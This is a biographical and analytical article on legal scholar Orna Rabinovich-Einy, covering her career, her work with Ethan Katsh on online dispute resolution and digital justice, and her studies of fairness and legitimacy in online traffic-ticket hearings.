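# Orna Rabinovich-Einy: Career and Work on Online Dispute Resolution

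## Education, posts and early research

Orna Rabinovich-Einy is a professor at the Faculty of Law of the University of Haifa in Israel. She studies how justice changes when people settle disputes online, through software or outside the courts. She is best known for *Digital Justice* (2017), which she wrote with the American legal scholar Ethan Katsh, and for her research on online courts. She now leads a laboratory on the automation of dispute resolution, funded by the European Research Council (ERC).

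Her subject grew out of alternative dispute resolution (ADR), the settling of disputes outside a court judgment. The parties may negotiate, or they may go to mediation, where a neutral person helps them reach an agreement but cannot impose one, or to arbitration, where a neutral person decides. Online dispute resolution (ODR) handles disputes through digital communication and software, on private platforms or in courts, with or without a human decision-maker. The Haifa Center for Law and Technology, in *Online Dispute Resolution*, gives as examples a billing error and a blocked social media account, which the user can contest from a phone or computer.

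Three measures of justice recur in her work: access to justice, procedural justice and substantive justice. Access to justice is how far people can bring or answer a claim despite barriers such as cost, distance, time and language. If a buyer pays a foreign seller for a telephone that arrives broken, access depends on whether the buyer can complain without hiring a lawyer abroad. Procedural justice is how fair the parties perceive the process to be, which here depends on whether buyer and seller each felt heard. Substantive justice is how just the outcome is, which here means whether the buyer got back the money the seller owed. The summary of her current project on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, describes the three in terms of barriers, perceived fairness and just outcomes. A procedure can meet one measure and fail another. A cheap and quick procedure may still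 produce the wrong result, and a party may lose a case but think the hearing was fair.

### Training and posts

Rabinovich-Einy received a B.A. and an LL.B. in law from Tel Aviv University in June 1998, both magna cum laude, and joined the Israeli bar the same year. In May 1999 she won a prize from an association of women lawyers in New York for an article on mediating sexual harassment disputes, according to the University of Haifa's staff page. Later that year she moved to Columbia Law School in New York on a Fulbright scholarship. She completed a master's degree (LL.M.) in May 2000, started her doctorate that September and joined the New York bar in 2001. In 2003 she qualified as a mediator with the Safe Horizon Mediation Center in New York. Columbia awarded her the doctorate (J.S.D.), on dispute resolution and technology, in October 2005.

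The staff page's earliest date for her at Haifa is also that month, when she became a fellow of the law faculty's Center for Law and Technology. From July 2006 to July 2008 she held a Marie Curie research grant from the European Community. The page doesn't date her appointment or promotions, and other profiles give different ranks. ICC's undated *Orna Rabinovich-Einy* has "Associate Professor" in its heading and "senior lecturer (with tenure)" in its text. It mentions *Digital Justice*, so it must be from about 2017 or later. The author note in The Portobello Bookshop's *Orna Rabinovich-Einy* combines the two titles as "associate professor (senior lecturer)", which suggests that the English title was at first a translation of the Israeli rank. The note to a journal reprint of the book's introduction, by Katsh and Rabinovich-Einy (2017), instead gives "Assistant Professor".

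Rabinovich-Einy was an associate professor in October 2019, when Dori (2019) interviewed her for the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist in *75% of Lawsuits Will be Handled Online Within a Decade*. The University of Haifa used the title "Prof." when it announced her ERC grant in April 2022 in *Prof. Orna Rabinovich-Einy receives ERC Consolidator grant* (2022). Israelis use "Prof." for both associate and full professors, so the announcement does not show whether she was a full professor by then. The university now describes her simply as a professor.

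She also heads the Haifa Conflict Resolution and Mediation Program, according to the Haifa Center for Law and Technology's *Prof. Orna Rabinovich-Einy*. Her third current post in Haifa is director of the DRA Lab, which houses the project for which she won the ERC grant in 2022. DRA stands for dispute resolution automation, her term for using algorithms in roles that human judges, arbitrators and mediators used to fill.

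Her longest affiliation outside Israel is with the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution (NCTDR) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which she joined in February 2006 and which still lists her as a fellow. Katsh and his colleague Janet Rifkin founded the centre in 1997 with support from the Hewlett Foundation. It was then called the Center for Information Technology and Dispute Resolution, sometimes with "National" in front, and several profiles of Rabinovich-Einy still use the old name. Katsh was the centre's director when *Digital Justice* came out. He is now professor emeritus, and the centre lists him as its founder. Leah Wing, who teaches legal studies at the university, is now the director.

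Much of the centre's recent work is writing standards. UMass Amherst (2026) reports that the centre and the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution (ICODR) issued standards for ODR in 2022, which the International Organization for Standardization adopted in 2025. In 2026 the two bodies issued guidance on AI for judges, lawyers, mediators and arbitrators. They advise practitioners to disclose when they use AI and to keep a human overseeing it, and they hold practitioners responsible for any decision made with its help. The Indian government also consulted the centre and ICODR on its national ODR policy.

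### eBay and the choice of subject

The auction site eBay was the first large market for ODR. Its buyers and sellers were strangers who might live in different countries, and few of their disputes were worth a lawsuit. In 1999 Katsh and Rifkin directed a pilot project to resolve these disputes online. The system that grew out of it handles more than sixty million disputes a year, according to the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution. The start-up SquareTrade worked with eBay on the early version, which ran on email, and Katsh helped SquareTrade develop its software.

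Rabinovich-Einy was at Columbia while this was going on. She told Dori that watching the system take shape during her doctorate "gave me a sense of something new that was being built". Her doctoral committee had three members. Eben Moglen taught her about the internet and society, Carol Liebman had first interested her in ADR, and Ronald Gilson advised on the commercial side of disputes.

In *Going Public*, Rabinovich-Einy (2002) described how SquareTrade worked in the spring of 2001. The parties first negotiated through the company's software, free of charge and without a mediator. The director of SquareTrade's mediator network told her by telephone that about 80% of cases ended at this stage. The remaining parties could pay a low fee for a human mediator, who dealt with each side separately, without the joint session that normally opens a conventional mediation. The company's 80% figure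 counts closed disputes, which could include buyers who gave up as well as buyers who got refunds. It does not measure how satisfied they were or whether the results were just.

She found that online bidding, which insurers were using to settle claims, replaced the human neutral more thoroughly. Each side entered a figure hidden from the other. If the two figures fell within a set range of each other, often 30%, the program split the difference. A claimant who would take $10,000 and an insurer who would pay $8,000 would settle at $9,000. In ordinary bargaining, neither side dares to name its real limit first, and a mediator can help by hearing both limits in confidence. In online bidding, software did this. But a practised user could work out which figure to enter to exploit the range. Charles Brofman of Cybersettle, one of the companies offering the service, thought consumers were too inexperienced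 to bargain with insurers this way and wanted the service kept for disputes between businesses.

eBay also had ways of making people behave that owed nothing to a court. Buyers and sellers rated each other, so a seller who cheated one customer risked losing the next. An escrow service could hold the buyer's money until the seller had delivered. Even the law in the background was different. Parties to a mediation usually bargain with an eye to what a court would award, which lawyers call bargaining "in the shadow of the law". When the parties live under different legal systems it is unclear whose law casts the shadow, and Katsh's answer, which Rabinovich-Einy took up, was that the marketplace's own rules did: "eBay law".

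### The articles of 2002 to 2012

In all the articles she wrote without Katsh in this decade, on subjects from car tyres to hospitals, Rabinovich-Einy asks what people lose and gain when disputes are handled outside the public courts.

*Going Public* examined privacy in alternative dispute resolution (ADR). Mediators, unlike judges, cannot compel people to produce information, so they promise confidentiality to get the parties to talk. Defenders add that some complaints, including those of sexual harassment, might never surface without a private channel. The critics Rabinovich-Einy discussed thought this privacy harmed everyone else. Owen Fiss had argued in 1984 that settlements deprive courts of the chance to interpret the law in public. Others warned that large companies could quietly buy off justified claims, and that women and minorities did worse without formal safeguards. Supporters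 replied that ADR should be compared with courts as they are, slow and expensive, where most civil claims end in a private settlement anyway.

Rabinovich-Einy argued that online mediation would change the terms of this debate. Typed messages leave a record that is easy to copy, and nobody can be certain of having erased it. She expected this to hold online mediation back in the short term, because people still valued their privacy. In the longer term, she expected people to become less concerned about privacy and the public to press for access as private bodies handled more disputes. Mediators would then keep the sessions confidential but publish the agreements. The World Intellectual Property Organization already did something similar with the results of its online arbitrations. Publication would let outsiders scrutinise settlements and give future disputants some guidance. This would meet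 only part of Fiss's objection, because a published settlement contains terms but no reasons and so cannot explain the law as a judgment can.

Publication might frighten parties away from mediation, but Rabinovich-Einy argued that they would still have good reason to try it, since nothing would be published if they failed to agree, and what they said in the sessions would stay private in any case. Her argument is plausible for a dispute over a parking ticket, but less so for a company that settles mainly to keep the terms private. She accepted that ODR might never suit the most sensitive disputes.

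She was less sure how publication would affect the balance between the parties. Marc Galanter had shown in the 1970s that litigation favours "repeat players", such as companies and government agencies, which keep returning to the same forum and can invest in one case to benefit later ones. In mediation, a repeat player might pick mediators whose past cases had gone its way. Published agreements would make this easier to do, but also easier for outsiders to notice. Rabinovich-Einy had found no data directly on this question. The whole article is a forecast based on legal argument and conversations with people who ran the early services. She ended it by asking whether, if private services came to hold a growing body of settlements, these would belong to the public or to the services and the parties.

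Her next article, *Balancing the Scales* (Rabinovich-Einy, 2003), started from a case in which secrecy had done harm. In August 2000 Ford announced a recall of Firestone tyres, fitted mainly to its Explorer model, which could come apart and make the vehicle roll over. The failures were eventually linked to more than 270 deaths and 700 injury cases in the United States. The article traced how many people had known about the problem beforehand. Arizona officials had complained to Firestone in 1996, insurance claims had alerted the company's financial staff by 1998, and a 1999 recall in the Middle East and South America was not reported to American regulators until 2000. Injured drivers and bereaved families sued, but the two companies settled most of the resolved cases one at a time, and many of the documents stayed sealed. Some plaintiffs had to promise not to help others with similar claims.

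She argued that the internet could make such contests more equal. Gathering evidence against a manufacturer used to be prohibitively expensive for a person who sued once in a lifetime and whose lawyer worked alone. Once documents were digital, lawyers in different cities could pool them and share the expense of research. She extended the argument to disputes that had nothing to do with technology and expected both courts and ADR to become fairer to weaker parties as a result.

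The tyre case supports the first step of this argument better than the last. Plaintiffs' lawyers learned about the defect, but many withheld what they knew from the authorities. A local television report set off the federal investigation. Better access to information strengthened individual claims but did not protect drivers who had not yet crashed. The plaintiffs were also an imperfect example of powerless people. As Rabinovich-Einy herself noted, people who bought an expensive vehicle tended to be fairly well off, and they were weak only compared with two multinational companies.

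In 2006 she wrote about accountability in mediation for the *Harvard Negotiation Law Review*. She had already raised the problem in *Going Public* that confidentiality keeps the public from examining either the mediator's conduct or the agreement. A court hearing is normally open and a losing party can appeal, but mediation has neither check. Technology leaves a written record that threatens privacy but also provides evidence. She had already argued that in disputes with government, a digital record could document an official's mistakes or abuses and deter others. In 2010 she and Roee Tsur argued for greater formality in ADR, drawing on Benoam, a private arbitration system that they described elsewhere as an "online private court". By then she was asking which features of courts private systems should adopt.

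Her articles on hospitals, published between 2007 and 2012, examined the same question within an organisation, where the threat of a malpractice suit affects how complaints are handled. A patient may want an explanation or an apology, but the hospital has reason to treat the complaint as the start of a lawsuit and say as little as possible. *Escaping the Shadow of Malpractice* (2011) addressed this problem. With Sagit Mor, Rabinovich-Einy wrote about relationships and the quality of care, and then *Consumed by Malpractice* (2012). She had organised a symposium on ADR in healthcare at Duke University in October 2010, during the academic year that Katsh spent at Haifa as a Fulbright chair. His article on electronic health records and the prevention of conflict appeared in the same 2011 volume of *Law and Contemporary Problems* as hers.

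## Digital justice: the work with Ethan Katsh

Katsh had been writing about the effect of electronic media on law since the 1980s. He published *Online Dispute Resolution* with Janet Rifkin in 2001, two years after their pilot for eBay.

By 2012, the year after Katsh's stay in Haifa, he and Rabinovich-Einy had published two joint pieces on dispute systems design, the planning of procedures by which an organisation or court handles a stream of disputes. Much of the work in this field concerned disputes inside large organisations. The United States Postal Service, for example, set up a mediation programme for discrimination complaints from its staff. Designers knew that the same kinds of dispute recurred, but they relied on the memories of the people who had handled them. Katsh and Rabinovich-Einy looked instead at eBay and Wikipedia, whose software kept records of disputes that could help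 identify their causes. They developed the idea in a 2014 article, in *Digital Justice* and an article on courts in 2017, in a 2021 chapter on AI, and in a 2025 article with Talia Schwartz-Maor.

### The fourth party

In a mediation or a trial, the disputants are the first two parties, and the neutral person who helps them or decides between them is the third. Katsh and Rifkin called technology the "fourth party" when it supports or replaces that person. In the introduction to *Digital Justice*, Katsh and Rabinovich-Einy trace the idea to eBay. Mediators in an eBay pilot handled almost 200 disputes in two weeks, but the company needed a system that could handle far more disputes than people writing emails could.

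SquareTrade therefore broke mediation down into tasks that software could do. Much of a mediator's work is managing information, such as hearing each side separately, helping them list possible solutions and drafting the agreement. SquareTrade's online forms collected some of the same information from buyer and seller and structured their exchange. The forms also helped each side see that the other had usually made a mistake rather than tried to cheat.

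Software can do varying amounts of a mediator's work. The online bidding that Rabinovich-Einy described in 2002 did the mediator's job of comparing two confidential figures. In an article also called *Digital Justice*, Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh (2014) discuss Smartsettle, a negotiation program that could suggest a better deal that left neither side worse off. They thought software might replace mediators in simple cases but would more often help them.

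### The argument of *Digital Justice*

The book begins with Dave deBronkart, an American cancer survivor who worked in the computer industry. Early in 2009 he copied his records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston into Google Health, a service for keeping medical data in one place. He then saw a report that his cancer had spread to his spine and that he had chronic lung disease, along with an urgent warning about his blood-pressure medication. He had none of these problems. The hospital had sent its insurance billing codes, which corresponded only loosely to illnesses, and Google had treated them as diagnoses.

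Katsh and Rabinovich-Einy argue first that digital life produces many disputes. In deBronkart's case, two complicated systems had exchanged data and one had misread it, though nobody had broken the law or meant any harm. The same can happen whenever someone swipes a card or opens an app. New products also go wrong in ways their makers did not foresee. In 2015 a German customer scanned the code on a bottle of Heinz ketchup and landed on a pornographic website, because Heinz had let the web address lapse after a promotion.

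The book cites an estimate that 3 to 5% of online transactions lead to a dispute, which came to more than 700 million disputes in 2015. Such totals are rough because, as Galanter had pointed out, disputes exist partly in the minds of the people involved and cannot be counted like births or deaths. The figure of sixty million disputes a year for eBay comes from an interview with the company's own director of ODR.

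Katsh and Rabinovich-Einy next argue that courts and ordinary ADR cannot reach most of these disputes. DeBronkart had spotted the error before it harmed him, so he had little to sue over. A court needs a room, a judge and usually lawyers, and a mediation needs a meeting and several hours of somebody's time. They also cite the fall in the share of American federal cases that go to trial, from 11.5% in the early 1960s to 1.8% in 2002. This is weaker evidence than the resources each hearing requires, since people who settle after filing a lawsuit have still used the court. In *Access to Digital Justice*, Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh (2017) mention a floating courthouse on the Amazon and court buses in Pakistan. These shorten the journey to court, but a judge must still hear the cases one by one.

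They then argue that the technology that causes disputes can also resolve them. DeBronkart wrote about the error on his blog, the *Boston Globe* put the story on its front page, and the hospital made sure the error would not happen again. The blog let him complain, but he also needed newspaper coverage, which most patients with a wrong record will not get. Katsh and Rabinovich-Einy want a routine channel for such complaints, as eBay has. eBay had the advantage of running the marketplace, so it could bring both sides into its system, but nobody was in that position between Beth Israel and Google.

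The last step is prevention. eBay studied its complaints, found common causes and changed the information and services on its site so that the same problems would not recur. A hospital could do the same if it recorded all patients' complaints about wrong diagnoses and noticed that they all came from billing codes. Katsh and Rabinovich-Einy compare this to satellite navigation, which uses data from other drivers' phones to steer a car around a traffic jam.

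The comparison also shows that prevention is weak when its data are wrong, because a system that learned from faulty records would repeat their mistakes. The alert about deBronkart's medication was meant to prevent harm, but it was wrong. His medical record also listed him as a 53-year-old woman. One study of the American Medicare programme found coding errors in 2.7% of nearly 11.9 million records.

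In his review, Pablo Cortés (2019) called the book "accessible and timely" and praised its examples. The examples make the first half of the argument persuasive, but the second half relies heavily on eBay, where most disputes came from accidents and misunderstandings between people who wanted the sale to work.

### Blurred boundaries

Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh argue that ODR blurs the lines between formal and informal, between public and private, and between resolving disputes and preventing them. Courts were formal and public, and their judgments guided everyone, while ADR was informal and private and dealt with one dispute at a time. A company that settles disputes and then redesigns its service to prevent more of them, for example, is doing something lawyers used to associate with courts.

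Wikipedia is their clearest example. Users with no training in dispute resolution designed some of its procedures, including a form of mediation that anyone could watch. The site also runs programs that delete abusive edits before any user complains. SquareTrade stopped asking eBay's buyers and sellers to keep their disputes secret because it had no practical way to enforce this.

The old boundaries were useful. High costs and strict rules kept courts from being overwhelmed with cases, and the boundaries also supported legitimacy, the belief that an institution deserves to be trusted and obeyed. People accept a mediated settlement because they agreed to it, and they accept a judgment because the court applies the same rules to everyone. An automated system on a private platform may offer little of this consent or consistency.

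Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh propose the written record as a substitute. A reviewer can compare the records of thousands of cases to find a biased mediator or a badly designed form, but this works only if someone independent has access to them. They also repeat Rabinovich-Einy's 2002 forecast that people would care less about privacy, and call the trend "most likely irreversible". They cite the habits of young internet users, which are weak evidence for such a broad forecast, particularly for disputes about health or marriage.

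### Courts that adopt ODR

In *The New New Courts*, Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh (2017) extended the argument to public courts. They used "new courts" for those that had introduced mediation since the 1970s. Reformers had hoped that mediation would be cheaper than a trial and would suit the parties better. In practice, lawyers often dominated the sessions, and mediators told the parties what a judge would probably decide. Critics concluded that courts had sacrificed fairness for efficiency. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh claim that the "new new courts", which use ODR, can improve efficiency and fairness at the same time.

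They support the claim with a distinction from Sagit Mor, who has written with Rabinovich-Einy about hospitals. Mor distinguishes between getting into the legal system, being able to use the law once there, and obtaining a just result. Online courts make it easier to get in because people can file a claim from a phone at any hour. They help people use the law by asking simple questions and giving information that fits the answers. To make results more just, a court can use its records to check whether women, minorities or consumers do worse under a particular procedure, and change the procedure if they do.

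British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in July 2016 for disputes in jointly owned buildings. A year later, it added small claims of up to C$5,000. A user first explores the case anonymously using software, and then the two sides try to negotiate online. If they fail, a human facilitator helps them, and the tribunal decides any issues still unresolved. Most parties appear without a lawyer.

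A plan for debt cases in New York shows how designers can build fairness into software. Between 80 and 90% of people sued for debt there did not respond, so they lost by default. The proposed system would ask debtors about their circumstances and would not let anyone with a complete defence negotiate a payment. Fixed phrases would keep the others from accidentally signing away their rights. Legal aid providers still feared that the system would help creditors most. The system was still untried when Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh wrote about it.

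Well-designed platforms could also fail. The Dutch platform Rechtwijzer helped couples negotiate a divorce online, and its users rated it highly. It closed in 2017 because too few people used it, it did not pay for itself, and its operators struggled to work with the justice system.

Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh acknowledge several dangers. An algorithm may rely on skewed data or reflect its programmer's prejudices, and one that keeps learning may behave in ways nobody can predict or explain. Court records contain private details, and researchers have identified people in data stripped of names. Hackers might steal the records, or companies might obtain them and use them to discriminate. Some people still cannot get online, so the two suggest phone access and staffed kiosks in courthouses. They also recommend constant monitoring of the algorithms and openness about the rules, but they concede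 that nobody has solved the problems of bias and secrecy.

Their history of the "new courts" is a reason for caution, because courts could use ODR mainly to save money, as they did with mediation. Ian Macduff (2017) discussed money in *Digital Justice: Between Enthusiasm and Caution*, a Kluwer Mediation Blog post about the field as a whole rather than a review of the book. He thought digital courts were driven both by the wish to help people kept out by cost and distance and by the fact that many governments could no longer afford a full justice system. A court under financial pressure has good reason to put cases online but much less reason to pay for the monitoring that Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh ask for.

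### AI and the prevention of disputes

By 2021 AI had begun to enter dispute resolution, mostly to predict outcomes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Dispute Resolution*, Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh (2021) expected AI to merge with ODR into a new form they called "AI-DR". A prediction can shape a settlement even if no machine decides the case, since both sides may bargain around the predicted figure. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh left open how designers should build such systems, but insisted that a process must be fair and accountable, and that people must see it as such, or it will lose its legitimacy.

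The 2025 article with Schwartz-Maor returns to how disputes arise. In 1981 William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat had described three stages in which a person recognises an injury (naming), holds someone responsible for it (blaming) and complains to them (claiming). Many grievances never become disputes, because people do not know that they have been harmed, cannot tell who did it or decide that a complaint is not worth the trouble. DeBronkart could name the problem only because he opened his record and saw illnesses he did not have. He then blamed the transfer of billing codes and made his claim publicly on his blog.

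In 2014, Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh suggested that software could merge the three stages into one, which they called "detecting". *AI and the Future of Disputing* (2025) draws on the experience of AI in healthcare to propose a separate "prevention" stage. It predicts that AI will change both how individuals raise claims and how organisations search their data for sources of conflict. In deBronkart's case, a program might have compared the codes with his doctors' notes and stopped the transfer. Another might have found the same mismatch in thousands of records and led the hospital to change what it sent.

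In the 1981 model, the injured person decides at each stage whether to go on. A preventive system leaves that decision to whoever holds the data, and the injured person may never learn that anything was wrong. This is welcome when a hospital corrects a code, but more troubling when the company that holds the data also caused the harm.

### Private platforms and hidden wrongs

eBay's experience shows how complaint figures can mislead. When the company put one more click between users and the complaint form, complaints fell. When it moved the page closer to the home page, they rose. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh take this as proof that easier access brings out problems that people would otherwise have dropped. But it also means that a platform can improve its figures without preventing a single dispute.

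Even when prevention succeeds, it can hide wrongdoing. If a platform refunds buyers before they notice a fault, the buyers lose nothing, but regulators may never hear of the seller. Rabinovich-Einy had seen in the Firestone case the harm that can result when a company keeps its knowledge of a fault to itself.

The law professor Mary Anne Franks made the most forceful criticism of the book in her *Harvard Law Review* piece *Justice Beyond Dispute* (2018). She accepted that ODR works well for online shopping and similar disputes, where both sides want a solution and the company wants to keep them as customers, but she objected to using it to handle abuse on social media. Katsh and Rabinovich-Einy had praised a Facebook tool that let users tell each other how a post made them feel and what they wanted done about it. They admitted that people could misuse the tool, but thought it showed an "advanced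 understanding of the role of dispute systems design".

Franks replied that this might suit a quarrel between friends but not rape threats or the publication of intimate pictures. Victims never agreed to deal with their attackers, who are often anonymous, and must find and report the material themselves, while the platform earns advertising money from the traffic. In these cases, technology may be closer to an opponent than to a helpful fourth party. Franks also objected to the book's focus on procedural justice, because a fair procedure inside an exploitative system can make the exploitation look acceptable.

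Franks's point about money is hard to answer. eBay wanted fewer angry users, whereas a social network can profit from anger. She was less fair in accusing Katsh and Rabinovich-Einy of technological determinism, the belief that society must adapt to whatever technology brings. They had written in 2014 that software carries the values and biases of the people who design it, and Franks praised their support for regulation. Still, they say little about whether a harmful product should exist. Facebook's live video went out before any moderator could see it, so hiring 3,000 more moderators could not stop the first broadcast of a violent crime. To do that, Facebook would have had to delay the video or end the service.

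Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh do cite one case of prevention on a social network. Nextdoor, a site for neighbours, announced in 2016 that it had cut racist posts by 75% by asking people who wrote about crime extra questions. The case shows that a platform can reduce abuse through design when it chooses to. However, the figure is Nextdoor's own, and it has the same problem as eBay's extra click, since some people who give up on the longer form may have a real crime to report.

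Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh propose to address the problem of control by building a public model first. Private platforms already handle hundreds of millions of disputes a year in secret. They argue that courts should be open about how they use data, setting a standard that companies might follow, but they do not explain what would make companies follow it. They are more specific about hidden wrongs. An online court that finds a pattern of harm could order the defendant to compensate everyone affected, including people who have not sued or do not know that they were harmed. A court has the power to force a company to do this, whereas a platform that found the same pattern in its own conduct would have to do it voluntarily.

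## Do online courts treat people more fairly?

Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh had claimed that online courts could be fairer as well as more efficient. Rabinovich-Einy tested part of that claim with Avital Mentovich of Haifa's School of Criminology and J.J. Prescott, a law professor at the University of Michigan. *Are Litigation Outcome Disparities Inevitable?* (Mentovich, Prescott and Rabinovich-Einy, 2020) compared how judges treated drivers in a courtroom with how they treated drivers they never saw. The three researchers knew of no earlier study on whether moving hearings online changed the gaps between social groups.

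Such gaps can arise in two ways. A judge may hold an implicit bias, a stereotype that influences them without their noticing. The procedure may also favour some people even if the judge is impartial, such as those used to speaking in formal settings. The three researchers call this structural bias. They expected written hearings to reduce both kinds, since the judge would not see the parties and everyone would get the same questions from the software. Some orchestras had similarly held auditions behind a screen, and hired more women as a result.

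### Traffic tickets on Matterhorn

The cases were ordinary traffic tickets from two Michigan district courts, one suburban and one urban. Both courts held informal hearings, where the driver and a police officer or prosecutor appeared in person before a judge or magistrate. One court added a written alternative in 2014 and the other in 2016. Both used Matterhorn, a platform that more than a hundred American courts and agencies had adopted by April 2020.

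A driver who uses Matterhorn finds the ticket on the court's website, answers a fixed list of questions and writes a statement asking for a lighter penalty. A police officer or prosecutor adds a recommendation. A human judge then reads the file and decides every case, usually by picking from a menu of charges and fines that the court set in advance. The judge sees the driver's name and can look up the driver's sex and date of birth, but does not see or hear the driver.

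The researchers studied 5,232 cases from 2012 to 2019 in which a judge had fined an adult driver. Judges heard 2,713 of these in person and 2,519 on Matterhorn. The sample left out drivers who simply paid the ticket or never replied, and the few who won their cases. The researchers looked at the size of the fine and whether the judge reduced the charge. A lesser charge puts fewer points on a driving licence, which can keep insurance costs down.

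In person, drivers over 35 paid $5.36 less than younger drivers, after adjustments for the charge, the judge, the date, the driver's home area and other differences. This gap alone does not prove bias, because younger drivers may have driven worse on the same charge in ways that a judge could see but the data did not record. If that fully explained the gap, older drivers should also have paid about $5 less online. They paid only about $1.30 less, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So moving hearings online appears to have removed about $4 of the gap, provided that similar people used both kinds of hearing.

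The same calculation for race and gender produces these differences in the average fine:

| Groups compared | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers over 35, against younger drivers | $5.36 lower | $1.31 lower |
| Black drivers, against all others | $6.42 higher | $0.58 lower |
| Women, against men | $1.74 lower | $0.45 lower |

The in-person gaps for age and race were statistically significant, but neither gender gap was. The age gap also affected drivers aged 26 to 35, most of whom had been driving for a decade or more, so a reasonable wish to teach new drivers a lesson would not fully explain it. Age made no clear difference to whether a judge reduced the charge, in person or online.

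In the courtroom, black drivers were fined $6.42 more than other drivers, about 4% of the average fine. (The article's text gives a gap of over $6 for both kinds of hearing combined, but its table gives $3.66.) Their odds of getting a reduced charge were 36% lower than other drivers'. If six in ten other drivers got a reduction, for example, slightly fewer than five in ten black drivers would. Online, the two groups' odds were almost equal. Young black men did worst in person, and their disadvantage also shrank online, although there were too few cases for a precise estimate.

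The researchers found no reliable gender gap in fines or charges, either online or face to face, but gender may still have mattered. In face-to-face hearings, women were more likely than men to get a reduced charge in the suburban court and somewhat less likely in the city court, so combining the two courts may have hidden both patterns. Matterhorn also did little to hide gender, because a first name usually reveals it.

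### Checks on the Michigan result

The most serious doubt is that drivers chose their own kind of hearing. Black drivers made up 29% of those at hearings before Matterhorn launched, but only 15% of those who used it. Perhaps judges would have treated the drivers who went online well in any setting. Mentovich and colleagues reasoned that, if so, the drivers still going to the courtroom would be those most exposed to bias, and the gaps there should have widened after the launch. They found no significant widening. The test is sensible but weak, because only 870 of the cases closed before the launch and it could have missed a modest change. The researchers accept that self-selection may explain part of the result.

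The police officer who wrote each ticket recorded the driver's race by sight, and nobody asked the driver to confirm it. Some tickets had no entry for race. The researchers repeated the analysis counting all of these drivers as black, then counting none of them as black, and got similar results both times. This check did not address tickets on which the officer recorded the wrong race. Investigators in Texas, for instance, had found many tickets on which officers recorded Hispanic drivers as white.

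Two judges decided 97% of the online cases, so the platform might have looked fair only because those two were unusually fair. The researchers compared these judges' own courtroom cases with their online ones, and the gaps shrank in the same way. This is the most convincing check because it compares each judge with himself or herself.

Prescott co-founded Court Innovations, which developed Matterhorn, and owned part of it when the article came out. The article discloses this on its first page, and the case records came from the courts' own systems. But the article describes the checks on self-selection, race and the judges only in footnotes, and the figures for at least some of them are available on request. Readers therefore have to take the most important tests partly on trust, in a study whose co-author stood to gain from a good result. A replication by researchers with no stake in the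 company would be worth more than another check by the same team.

The data also left out drivers' past offences, which a judge may properly consider. The courts' rules on who could use Matterhorn made the drivers' records more similar but not identical.

Even if the result holds, its cause is uncertain. Matterhorn hid faces, but it also gave people time to write, let them ask a friend for help and offered judges a menu of penalties. For drivers overall, the odds of a reduced charge were about seven times higher online than in person. Hiding faces is unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the menu, or the kind of driver who chose the platform, probably mattered too. Younger drivers may also be better at putting their case in writing than at arguing with an older judge.

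According to the article's abstract, the disparities "fade" online. Rabinovich-Einy's statement on her laboratory's website that the racial disparities "were eliminated" is too strong, because a gap that is not statistically significant may still exist. In the suburban court alone, the improvement in black drivers' chances of a reduced charge was not significant. The study also did not test decisions by AI.

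### Whether people trust the procedure

A written hearing removes the conversation with the judge, which could reduce the court's legitimacy. Research in courtrooms and on police stops suggests that people judge legal authorities largely by whether officials treated them with respect and let them tell their story, and much less by whether they won or lost.

To see whether this also held online, the same three researchers surveyed people who had just used Matterhorn in two Michigan district courts. Of the 934 people who took part in online cases there between December 2019 and August 2020, 216 (23%) completed the survey in return for a gift card worth $15 to $30. They rated procedural justice and access to justice (the cost, length, complexity and convenience of the case). They also said how far people should obey the courts and whether the courts shared their values, which the researchers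 combined into a legitimacy score. All scores ran from 1 to 5.

People who rated procedural justice one point higher rated legitimacy 0.46 points higher on average. How satisfied they were with the decision made no detectable difference to their legitimacy rating, as in earlier research on physical courts. Among people who gave procedural justice the same rating, those who rated access to justice one point higher rated legitimacy 0.17 points higher on average.

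This average combines two income groups with very different results. Among people earning less than $40,000 a year, a one-point higher score for access was associated with a 0.42-point higher score for legitimacy, and a one-point higher score for procedural justice with a 0.25-point higher score. Among people earning more, the increase associated with procedural justice was 0.64 points, and access had no detectable link with legitimacy. One plausible reason is that people who lose wages by going to court give more credit to a court that spares them the trip.

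Rabinovich-Einy describes access as "the main predictor" of legitimacy for people on low incomes. The study's wording is more cautious, because a one-point step on the access scale may not mean the same as a one-point step on the procedural justice scale. The study also cannot show that access led people to see the courts as legitimate, since people who already trusted the courts may have rated their own cases more favorably. Everyone surveyed had used Matterhorn, so the results cannot show whether online courts have more or less legitimacy than courtrooms. The survey also missed people who never reached an online hearing, whose views on access would matter most.

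### Writing or video

During the pandemic, courts that went online typically used video rather than writing. Mentovich and colleagues warned that video leaves a person's race visible and still requires people to speak well on the spot. Their results therefore provide little evidence about video hearings, which became the most familiar kind of online hearing.

Rabinovich-Einy, the legal scholar Ayelet Sela and the lawyer Sivan Shachar compared appeals heard on documents alone with appeals heard by video at an Israeli administrative tribunal. The appeals came from businesses and concerned compensation for COVID-19 losses. Rabinovich-Einy reports that both formats worked well for access to justice and procedural justice, and that participants thought the video hearings slightly fairer. The three researchers' 2025 article on the tribunal also covers how the move online affects the professionalism,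 accessibility, efficiency and fairness of Israeli tribunals in general, according to the University of Haifa's *Online Justice Systems*.

Rabinovich-Einy had predicted the opposite of this small preference for video, though for a different group. In an interview for *Digital trial*, on the Israeli science website Hayadan, she described a planned study of American landlords and tenants, with cases supplied through Matterhorn. She expected people to rate written hearings highest for fairness and access, and video hearings lowest. A tenant can ask relatives or neighbours for help with a written statement, but may have a poor internet connection or no quiet room for a video call. Business owners probably have fewer of these problems, so the Israeli result does not refute her prediction about tenants.

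An earlier experiment by Sela suggests that a court could combine the two. Students at Stanford University took part in what they thought was a test of an online system for handling breaches of the honour code. They felt most fairly treated when they wrote to the judge and the judge replied with recorded video messages. A court could do the same without the judge seeing the person's face.

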